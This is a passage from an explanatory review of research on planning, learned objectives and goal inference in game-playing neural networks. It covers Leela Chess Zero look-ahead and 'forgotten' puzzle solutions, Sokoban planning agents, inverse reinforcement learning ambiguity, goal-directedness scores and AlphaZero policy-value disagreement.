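The network also seems to handle checkmates separately. The layer 12 head mattered more in lines that ended in mate, and a neighbouring head mattered more in lines that didn't. This difference could be part of a computation that recognises a win, or a learned response to positions where mates tend to occur. Cruz says these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that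 even when the network does look ahead, learned priors can override the result.

### Plans in Sokoban agents that never used tree search

The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each level has four boxes and four targets, and because the player can push boxes but not pull them, one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it runs three rounds of computation per move. The agents learned by trial and error from reward, with no tree search and no built-in model of the game, so their policies, unlike AlphaZero's, are not distilled from search.

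Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Drawn on the board, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

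To test whether the agent's plans control its behaviour, researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited its activations to mark the short route as never used and point the first step towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

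| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using a random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using a random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The agent also behaved like a planner when given time. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the plan they decoded predicted its later actions more accurately. Bush and colleagues show examples of it adapting to levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appear and disappear, but these examples don't measure how often it succeeds.

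Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on harder standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan sent a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time, and in 82.5% of cases the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A store of tendencies could do this only if it happened to contain good moves for the unusual positions that the edits produced.

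The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles, so the circling seems to give the network more time to compute. The circling may itself be a learned tendency, but it would serve no purpose if the network did not benefit from the extra computation.

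The planning has limits outside the training levels. The original network accepted only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the border. With a new output stage built from probes, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 on, regardless of how much thinking time it was given.

### An objective or only a procedure?

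An agent can plan without representing what the plan is for. The experiments on Leela found information about future moves and the links that carry it, but not what makes one line of play count as better than another. To locate an objective, researchers would have to find the part of the network that marks some outcomes as favourable and show that changing it redirects the plans toward different outcomes.

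Bush and colleagues' edits changed the agent's route but not the outcome it had to reach, since an edit counted only if the agent still put every box on a target. The edits are good evidence that a plan guides the agent's actions, but they don't distinguish the plan from the objective.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for an objective more directly, by trying to find a representation of each plan's value. They didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. A failed probe is weak evidence, because the value might be represented in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

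In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights build a plan and did find something that resembles a value. Some parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, record the direction in which a box or the agent will leave each square. Learned filters start short paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend these paths one square at a time. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random.

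In the path channels, targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and the network selects the path with the strongest activation. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the channels therefore work much like a learned value function. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning.

The most convincing part of this argument is that the filters responding to target squares start the backward half of every plan, which makes them a plausible place for goal content. A direct test would be to make these filters respond to another kind of square. If the agent then pushed boxes there as skilfully as before, its goal would be separate from its planning skill. If it played much worse, the two would be more closely linked than the value-function reading implies.

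Looking for an agent's goals by inspecting its network can mislead, as this agent's preference for short routes shows. The training reward subtracts 0.1 per step, so shorter solutions get a higher reward, but the path channels don't record this penalty or the length of a path. The agent favours short routes because paths grow at a fixed speed, and a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An engineer who searched these channels for the step penalty would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was indifferent to length. If the designers later dropped the penalty, the agent would keep taking short routes until further training changed how its paths grow.

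The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce a policy that plans, but not that AlphaZero's prior contains a similar planner. The Sokoban network learned directly from reward and can refine a plan over many steps, whereas Leela's policy learned from visit distributions and computes its answer in one pass. For distilled policies, the evidence so far supports look-ahead in some tactical positions but does not establish what the look-ahead is for.

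### One policy, many rewards

If we can't find a network's objective by examining its internals, we could try to infer it from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, or a record of an agent's behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would explain it, but many reward functions always do. Even if we know that an agent acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains its behaviour, because every action is optimal under that reward.

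More flexible methods assume that an agent usually, but not always, takes the better action. A convenient version is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\mathrm{ref}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_b \mathrm{ref}(b)\,\exp\!\big(r(b)/\lambda\big)}$$

Here ref is a reference policy, which the agent would follow if all rewards were equal. The reward for action *a* is *r(a)*, and λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to the reference. This formula is the exponential search formula from earlier, with the prior as the reference and the value estimate as the reward.

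An agent chooses between two actions, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The weight for A is 0.8 and the weight for B is 0.2 × *e*², or 1.478, so the agent takes B 65% of the time. Doubling both the rewards and λ changes the exponent for B from 1/0.5 to 2/1, which is still 2, so the policy stays the same.

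The reference policy makes the ambiguity worse. For two actions, the formula reduces to

$$\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \log\frac{\mathrm{ref}(B)}{\mathrm{ref}(A)} + \frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\lambda}$$

An observer can measure only the left side, which is about 0.61 here. Many combinations on the right give that number:

| Reference probability of B | Reward of B minus reward of A | λ | How often the agent takes B |
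|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.65 | 0 | any | 65% |
| 0.90 | −0.79 | 0.5 | 65% |

The agent with a reference of 0.65 is acting only from habit. The agent with a reference of 0.90 gets less reward from B but still usually takes it because its habit is strong. So we can't tell from the behaviour which action gives the agent more reward, or how much more.

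Distillation creates the same problem over time. While a search is running, an engineer can read the prior, the values and λ separately. Once the policy has learned to reproduce the result, only the combination remains. Under the exponential rule, if every round of training uses the same values *Q* and the same λ, then after *k* rounds a policy that started as *P*₀ has become

$$P_k(a) \propto P_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

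Ten rounds with an advantage of 0.1 produce the same policy as one round with an advantage of 1. A prior that puts nearly all its probability on one move may therefore reflect either a large difference in value or a small one repeated over many searches.

Watching an agent in more situations helps identify its goal, because one reward function then has to explain all of them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe conditions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see everything relevant, act optimally and generalise perfectly, and the observer must be able to design new environments for it. Leela's policy does not act optimally, since it misses many of the longer forced mates.

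### Scoring a policy against a candidate goal

A more modest approach is to propose a goal and measure how well it predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure of this, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

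The method starts from a candidate utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of competence, it constructs the most random policy that achieves that level. With a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]\big)$$

where β is zero for an agent that acts at random and grows as the agent gets better at reaching the goal. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, compared with guessing at random:

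$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\big]$$

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that choice a probability of 80%, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under that prediction is −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

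This deals with the ambiguity of scale, because if the utilities double, the best β halves, and the prediction and score stay the same. The score doesn't resolve the ambiguity about habits, however, because it compares every policy with uniform random behaviour and measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, whatever produced it. If actions A and B lead to different outcomes, and the candidate goal is B's outcome, all five agents in the table above score 0.045, including the agent acting from pure habit and the agent that gets less reward from B.

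The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Because β can be negative, a policy that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. That would be a serious omission for an engineer who has reversed the goal of a game, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance.

### Choosing the candidates

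When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions and reports the highest score, so the result depends on the class. MacDermott and colleagues showed this on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, and a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did.

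If the candidate goals include preferences over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did. Even a table of memorised chess moves would get this score. The score will be misleadingly low if the candidates leave out the outcome that the agent actually pursues. For a policy prior, the sensible candidates are results such as winning, losing or capturing pieces, and the most informative positions are those where these goals favour different moves.

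Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take this dependence to mean that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Someone trying to win a tennis match may be trying to win by some margin, or within some number of minutes, and the goal can be refined like this endlessly. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That description is fair, but an engineer can still use the measure to find which of two specified goals fits better. Their objection is stronger when the goals differ only in situations that the test doesn't include, as with the two searches that disagree only about games longer than 300 moves.

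The score also depends on which states the agent visits. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead the agent to different states. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a goal that merely correlates with it should not.

Later work on the measure mainly critiques it or studies other kinds of agent, and no one appears to have applied it to an AlphaZero-type prior. That would be difficult because the calculation requires a near-optimal policy for each candidate goal at every level of competence, which is manageable on a grid of 40 squares but would need drastic approximation in chess. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend the method to goals defined over a network's internal activations, which could connect it to the kind of probing done on Leela.

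Arghal and colleagues combine the two approaches without using this score. They gave a language model grid mazes to solve, compared its moves with optimal ones, and used probes to decode its map of the maze and its planned actions. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Its behaviour in the mazes with a door could not have revealed this tendency, because fetching the key was always optimal there.

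One could test this in chess by taking a position where a sacrifice leads to mate, changing the board so that the sacrifice no longer works, and counting how often the policy still plays it. Jenner and colleagues created many boards of this kind for their patching experiments, but they kept only those on which Leela gave the old move less than 10% probability. This selection excludes the cases where the policy repeats a move that no longer works.

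## Which wins when the policy and the value head disagree?

AlphaZero's loss never compares the policy with the value head, so the two can disagree about a position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for such disagreements in tic-tac-toe, a 4-by-4 version of it, and Connect Four, all of which have known solutions. In tic-tac-toe they could check the value head against the true result of every legal position. Their agents soon played perfectly with search, but the value head was badly wrong in about 4% of positions, for example predicting a near-certain loss for a player who could force a win. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never met in training. In many cases the policy still picked the winning move, though they give examples of this rather than a count.

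The two heads disagree about what to do only when the prior favours one move and the value head gives a higher score to the position after a different move. The value head's score for the current position doesn't directly affect the agent's next move, because the search compares the scores of the positions that the moves lead to. If the current position's score is wrong, the error affects play earlier in the game, when the search is deciding whether to enter that position.

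In games this small, even a short search reaches many actual game outcomes, which probably explains how the agents could play perfectly with faulty networks. In a later version of the study, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) removed the search and had the agents sample moves from the policy. They did considerably worse against a perfect opponent. Some of the drop may come from sampling instead of playing the top move, but it fits Grupen's conclusion that search hides flaws in both heads.

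### Measuring the disagreement

Grupen and colleagues measure misalignment by turning the value head into a second policy. For each move *a*, they take the value head's estimate *v(s′<sub>a</sub>)* of the position after the move, counted here for the player making the move, and convert the estimates into probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}, \qquad \text{misalignment} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_p, \pi_v)$$

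Here π<sub>p</sub> is the visit distribution from the search, not the raw prior. The search has already used the value head and, in small games, exact results. The measure would therefore show no conflict if the raw prior favoured a losing move and the search corrected it. It could also show a conflict that the prior had nothing to do with, if the search found a win by reaching the end of the game.

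The conversion to probabilities is also too flat. Values run only from −1 to 1, so if a player has one winning move and one losing move and the value head scores both perfectly, the winning move gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.88$$

A search that correctly gives the winning move all its visits would then have a misalignment score of −log 0.88, or 0.13, instead of zero. The score for a correct search rises with the number of moves. In a Connect Four position where one column wins and the other six lose, perfect values give the winning column a probability of only 0.55, and the misalignment is 0.59.

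In one comparison by Grupen and colleagues, an agent that began its training games from random positions had almost no large value errors, yet its misalignment score was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They take this as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The higher score could also mean that the agent's search had become more certain of the right moves, since the measure penalises that certainty.

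Grupen and colleagues' remedy changes the training data but not the loss. During training, the agent sometimes draws its move from π<sub>v</sub> instead of the visit distribution. For every position it stores, it also stores a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy, choosing the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. They say the first change pushes the heads to agree because either one may have to choose the next move. Since the loss is unchanged, a more likely explanation is that value-based moves lead to positions the search would have avoided, and both heads then learn from those positions.

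The remedy roughly halved the misalignment score across all tic-tac-toe positions. For the larger games, the researchers made a trained AlphaZero agent play its least favoured moves for 100,000 games and collected endgame positions that its value head misjudged.

| Game | Positions | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, with remedy | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
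| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The largest reduction is from 1.41 to 0.327, about 76%. But these positions were chosen because AlphaZero got them wrong, so it was bound to look bad on them. A freshly trained AlphaZero agent that wasn't used to select the positions would be a fairer comparison.

### Three chess positions

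Disagreements about which move to play are easier to see in chess, where a search rarely reaches the end of the game. *Impartial Games* (2022) lists the prior and the value head's estimates side by side for several positions, using an older Leela Chess Zero network. The estimates below are expected scores after each move, where a win counts as 100%.

| Position | Move | Prior | Expected score after the move | Result of the search |
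|---|---|---|---|---|
| White can force mate in two | Queen sacrifice (wins) | 16.0% | 79.4% | Switches to the sacrifice after 11 nodes, sees the mate after 15 |
| | Knight move | 60.7% | 36.2% | |
| Pawn endgame | Pawn to c4 (wins) | 20.7% | 90.3% | Finds the winning move after a few nodes |
| | Pawn to a4 (loses) | 50.4% | 18.4% | |
| White can force mate in five | Rook to c2 (wins) | 16.5% | 63.5% | Misses the mate after more than a million nodes |
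| | Rook check on a5 | 35.9% | 64.5% | |

In the first two positions, the prior gives the wrong move a much higher probability than the right one, but the value head rates the position after the right move clearly higher, and the search switches to that move almost at once. In the third, the value head rates the two rook moves about equally, so the search stays with the one that has the higher prior. A move with a prior of 16.5% would still get many visits in a search of a million nodes (positions added to the search tree), so the problem probably lies later in the line, where the search would need a move that has a very low prior or a misleading value.

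### Right moves that disappear in the last layers

Three hand-picked positions can't show how often a conflict ends each way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, examines thousands of positions. They studied the same 15-layer Leela transformer in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, and read out what its policy would be at each layer.

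Each layer of a transformer adjusts a running set of activations. To get the policy at a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the adjustments from all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and fed the result to the network's ordinary policy head. This method, known as the logit lens, shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In a tournament between these policies, the one read before the first layer had a rating of 351 Elo. Strength rose to about 1,000 in the early layers, barely improved through the middle ones, and then reached 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output.

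The network sometimes ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its output. Sandmann and colleagues, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, found 8,648 puzzles where this happened, which they call forgotten puzzles. The corresponding set of puzzles that the network solved has 23,601 positions. In every forgotten puzzle, the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution once the earlier ones had been played, so it could finish the combination if someone else played the first move. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in Leela networks of other sizes.

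In one position, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1. The sacrifice has 88% of the probability two layers before the output, 31% at the penultimate layer and 5.8% in the output. The policy's final choice, at 37%, is a quiet queen retreat to c8 that leaves Black losing.

The sacrifice was already the top move after the first layer, at 46%, so the network may not have calculated the mate before rejecting it. The move captures a piece and gives check, and the early layers tend to favour captures. Some of the 8,648 intermediate solutions could therefore be correct by chance.

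To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests. They took puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the penultimate layer ranked the right move first, then cut the single attention link that carries information back from the follow-up move. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead cut all 4,095 other links in the same attention head. Also cutting a second, similar link raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore contributes to a good part of the intermediate solutions. The figures are lower bounds because the same information can travel by other routes.

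The forum post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* argues that all of Jenner and colleagues' evidence for look-ahead also fits a network that has learned to recognise patterns spanning several moves. The network's output on a forgotten puzzle is wrong under either explanation, but if the post is right, the error may involve no calculation, only a learned pattern against the combination that outweighs another in favour of it.

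### The value head notices one move late

The value head could have corrected the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the one after the policy's move. In the example, it puts Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the queen sacrifice and 0.3% after the retreat.

But the value head doesn't predict the win before the sacrifice. In the example's starting position, it gives Black a 1.4% chance. For the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. For the solved puzzles, the averages are 63.0% and 88.6%. So the two heads broadly agree about the puzzle position, and they disagree only when something evaluates the positions one move ahead.

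Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure with a standard identity. The value of a position under some policy is the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by how often the policy plays them:

$$V(s) = \sum_a P(a)\,V(s_a)$$

On forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%, and that move's weighted chance of winning is 75.7%. It therefore contributes about 12.8 percentage points to the chance of winning expected if the raw policy chose the next move. Other moves contribute about 10 more, for a total of 23.0%. The value head's direct estimate is close to this, at 21.6%. All these chances of winning are for the player to move in the puzzle position.

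That match is odd, because the value head learned from games that Leela played with search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. An agent that picked moves in proportion to those visits would win roughly 0.931 × 0.756, or 70%, of the time through that move alone. The value head therefore underestimates the chance of winning in the games it was trained to predict. A likely reason is that both heads read the same trunk, which doesn't represent the win clearly enough for either to detect it.

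The location of the override supports this. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the override happened in the final feed-forward step. That step is part of the shared trunk, so replacing only the policy head would leave the override in place. The value head is also a less independent check than it looks, because its score for a position can share the policy's blind spot.

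### How much search does the right move need?

The search can use the value head's estimates of positions one move ahead. The queen sacrifice shows how quickly this can happen. The prior gives it 5.8%, behind the retreat with 37.0%, another queen move with 24.7% and a rook move with 13.3%. The value head scores the three alternatives almost equally, as near-certain losses. If an untried move starts with the same low value, PUCT picks the move with the highest *P*/(1 + *N*), and tries the alternatives 6, 4 and 2 times before it reaches the sacrifice on the 13th simulation.

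The value head then estimates a near-certain win, and the sacrifice's *Q* jumps almost two points above its rivals'. If the estimate holds up in the positions that follow, every later simulation goes to the sacrifice, and by the 19th it has more visits than the retreat. The prior has delayed the right move by about a dozen simulations but has no lasting effect on the choice.

Sandmann and colleagues measured the delay across the whole set by running Leela's engine with its default settings and different node limits. They also ran it with a policy read from the penultimate layer and the same value head, which isolates the effect of the prior. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move.

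| Nodes | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, penultimate-layer policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, penultimate-layer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

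With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal policy's 0% and 100% reflect how the researchers sorted the puzzles. As the search grows and the prior's weight falls, the engine follows the value head in nearly every conflict. But it still needs more search to find the right move on forgotten puzzles when it uses the normal policy. With 8 nodes, it solves 54% of them using that policy, compared with 75% using the policy read one layer earlier.

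The last layer helps on the solved puzzles, but its advantage almost disappears after a few nodes. Across the two sets combined, the normal policy solves about 73% of the puzzles with one node, and the penultimate-layer policy solves about 68%. With 8 nodes, the normal policy solves about 88% and the penultimate-layer policy about 92%. These totals cover only hard tactical puzzles and exclude any that no layer solved. In whole games without search, the normal policy is about 600 Elo stronger.

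The search that produces training targets resolves the conflict even more firmly. It ran for a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles, and the right move was the most visited in 99.4% of them. Its settings help because they treat every unvisited root move as a certain win, so in practice even a root move with almost no prior probability gets at least one evaluation.

The training search missed the right move in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search was unlikely to return to it. When the policy and the value head are both wrong about a move, a longer search has to find the refutation deeper in the tree, and the position from *Impartial Games* shows that even a million nodes may not be enough.

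Leela's training objective doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles, because the policy's target would have been the winning move if such positions had come up in training. Sandmann and colleagues think they most likely never did. If so, the policy's behaviour there must have carried over from other positions.

### A late turn towards safe moves

The forgotten correct moves are usually checks or captures, and the solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of cases, the policy replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and tested this with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. Each term scores one feature of a position, such as king safety or the threats against a player's pieces.

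For a given term *c* and layer ℓ, they computed how much the term would change on average if the player drew a move from that layer's policy:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_a \pi_\ell(a)\,\big[c(s_a) - c(s)\big]$$

If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its average change in king safety is +11 points. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

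This trend alone doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting. Late layers also play much better chess, and their moves may be safer because safer moves are often better. To test for causation, Sandmann and colleagues used the 10,000 ordinary positions to find the direction in the network's activations that most increases the output's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the penultimate layer's activations in the opposite direction, on all 64 squares, by half their typical size.

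On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network had to find the whole solution, this steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set, steering recovered 71.7%. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

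The steering might have worked by making the network play more checks and captures, whatever their risk. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice, so any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues compared 31 Stockfish terms and found that the terms more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better. But three of the four safety terms, including opponent threats, steered better than this trend predicts. Caution about risk therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though the terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

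The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In these cases, it can't have just recovered a move that an earlier layer had ranked first. Making the network less cautious probably also raises the probability of sharp moves that it had never ranked first, which helps on puzzles because sharp moves are so often the solution.

### A preference or a rule of thumb?

The caution could be a small part of the policy's goals. The policy would then favour a safe king or a quiet position for its own sake, and give up some chance of winning to get it. The steering results fit this well, because a single direction computed from ordinary games accounts for much of the behaviour across thousands of unrelated puzzles. The policy also plays cautiously in positions where the network contains information about the winning line.

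The other reading is that caution is a rule of thumb for winning. Most queen sacrifices in ordinary chess just lose the queen. Suppose the network can't distinguish between a set of positions, a certain sacrifice works in 6% of them, and the training search gets every one right. The loss is then lowest when the policy assigns the sacrifice a 6% probability in all of them. A policy aimed only at winning would therefore look overcautious in the positions where the sacrifice works, and a puzzle collection consists of such positions.

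More of the evidence supports the rule of thumb. The last layer, which does most of the overriding, adds about 600 Elo in whole games and raises the median probability of the right move on the solved puzzles from 47% to 80%. The caution also often doesn't prevent a sacrifice, since 26% of the solved puzzles in the general set involve one. The value head misses the same wins. If the policy recognised these wins and declined them out of a taste for safety, one would expect the value head to predict a win, because it was trained on games in which search would have played the winning moves.

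Sandmann and colleagues also lean toward this view. Although they speak of "safety priors" overriding a solution, they describe these priors as sensible generalisations from training that fail in rare tactical positions. But the caution can't be a perfect rule of thumb, because the network has some information that would separate winning sacrifices from losing ones, and its last layers don't make full use of it.

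Whole games would be a better test than more puzzles. If the steered policy played the unsteered one, both without search, and lost, the caution would be helping the network win from ordinary positions. If it drew level or won, the network would be more cautious than winning requires, which would be consistent with a preference for caution. The experimenters would need to try several steering strengths, because steering too strongly in any direction will damage the network.

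Another test could vary how hard the win is to recognise. It would use forced mates of two to five moves and, at each length, compare those that begin with a sacrifice with those that begin with a safer-looking move. If the policy favours safer-looking moves only as a rule of thumb, the gap between the two groups should nearly vanish for the mates that are easiest to see. If it prefers safety for its own sake, some gap should remain even there.

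Researchers could also start some of Leela's training games from puzzle positions, where the search would supply training targets that favour the sacrifices. If the policy learned to play sound sacrifices in new puzzles and stayed cautious elsewhere, the override came from a lack of examples. If it still declined them after long training on such targets, a lack of examples would not explain the override, though the network might be too small to tell the positions apart.

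## Can a prior bring in preferences that the reward never expressed?

Leela's caution is hard to classify because its policy and value heads learned from the same games. Some other programs search for wins using a prior from a different source, usually records of human play. If such a program has a habit that doesn't help it win, the habit probably came from the prior.

An outside prior could affect an agent's choices in three ways. It could break ties between moves that the search values equally. It could lead the agent to play a slightly worse move that the prior favours. Or it could give good moves so little probability that the search never evaluates them.

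Under PUCT, a longer search weakens the second and third effects, since λ falls and even unlikely moves eventually get visits. But it doesn't remove tie-breaking. If moves *a* and *b* have the same value *Q*, the formula for the ideal visit shares gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\lambda P(a)/(\alpha - Q)}{\lambda P(b)/(\alpha - Q)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

λ cancels, so the two moves share their visits in the same ratio as their priors, however long the search runs. The exponential version of the formula gives the same ratio. An agent that plays its most-visited move will therefore choose whichever of the tied moves has the higher prior.

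A reward does not distinguish between choices that it scores equally. AlphaZero earns the same +1 for a quick checkmate as for a slow one. If its prior favoured slow wins and its search valued both at +1, more search would not make it win faster. In practice, estimated values are rarely exactly equal, so small errors in them also affect which move it chooses.

### AlphaGo's human prior

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search worked better with the human-imitating policy as its prior than with the stronger self-trained one. The value network, which predicts who will win when a particular policy plays both sides, worked better in the search when it was based on the self-trained policy than on the human-imitating one. AlphaGo therefore combined a human-style prior with evaluations that assumed a stronger, less human player.

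Silver and colleagues attribute the benefit of the human prior to people considering a more varied set of moves, which fits the PUCT formula. If a move's prior drops from 10% to 1%, the search needs roughly a hundred times as many simulations before it first tries that move, so a confident prior can keep the search from finding a good move. On this account, the human prior helped because it kept fewer moves out of the search, not because of human taste.

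They give no figures for this comparison, and the explanation is a guess. One could test it by flattening the self-trained policy until it was as varied as the human one. If the flattened policy worked at least as well in the search as the human one, diversity would be enough to explain the difference.

AlphaGo's results measure only wins, so they don't show whether the prior also brought in human preferences. Human habits could also have entered through the evaluations. AlphaGo's best version gave half the weight in each evaluation to a rollout, and the small policy that chose the rollout's moves had also learned from human games. Removing the policy network would therefore have left some human habits in place.

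### Searching for moves that people would play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted the human prior to influence the result because they were trying to build programs that play as well as strong people and choose similar moves. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that imitate Lichess players of particular ratings. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. In each game, a single human-trained network supplied both the prior and the value estimates for an ordinary PUCT search with 50 simulations.

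Grill and colleagues showed that such a search approximately maximises value minus λ times the KL divergence from the prior. With 50 simulations, λ is about *c*/7, where *c* is the exploration constant. Jacob and colleagues varied *c* and measured how often the program's top choice matched the human's move, and how often the program beat its own network playing without search. The chess results below are for the Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

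| *c* | λ | Chess: match with human moves | Chess: win rate | Go: match with human moves | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
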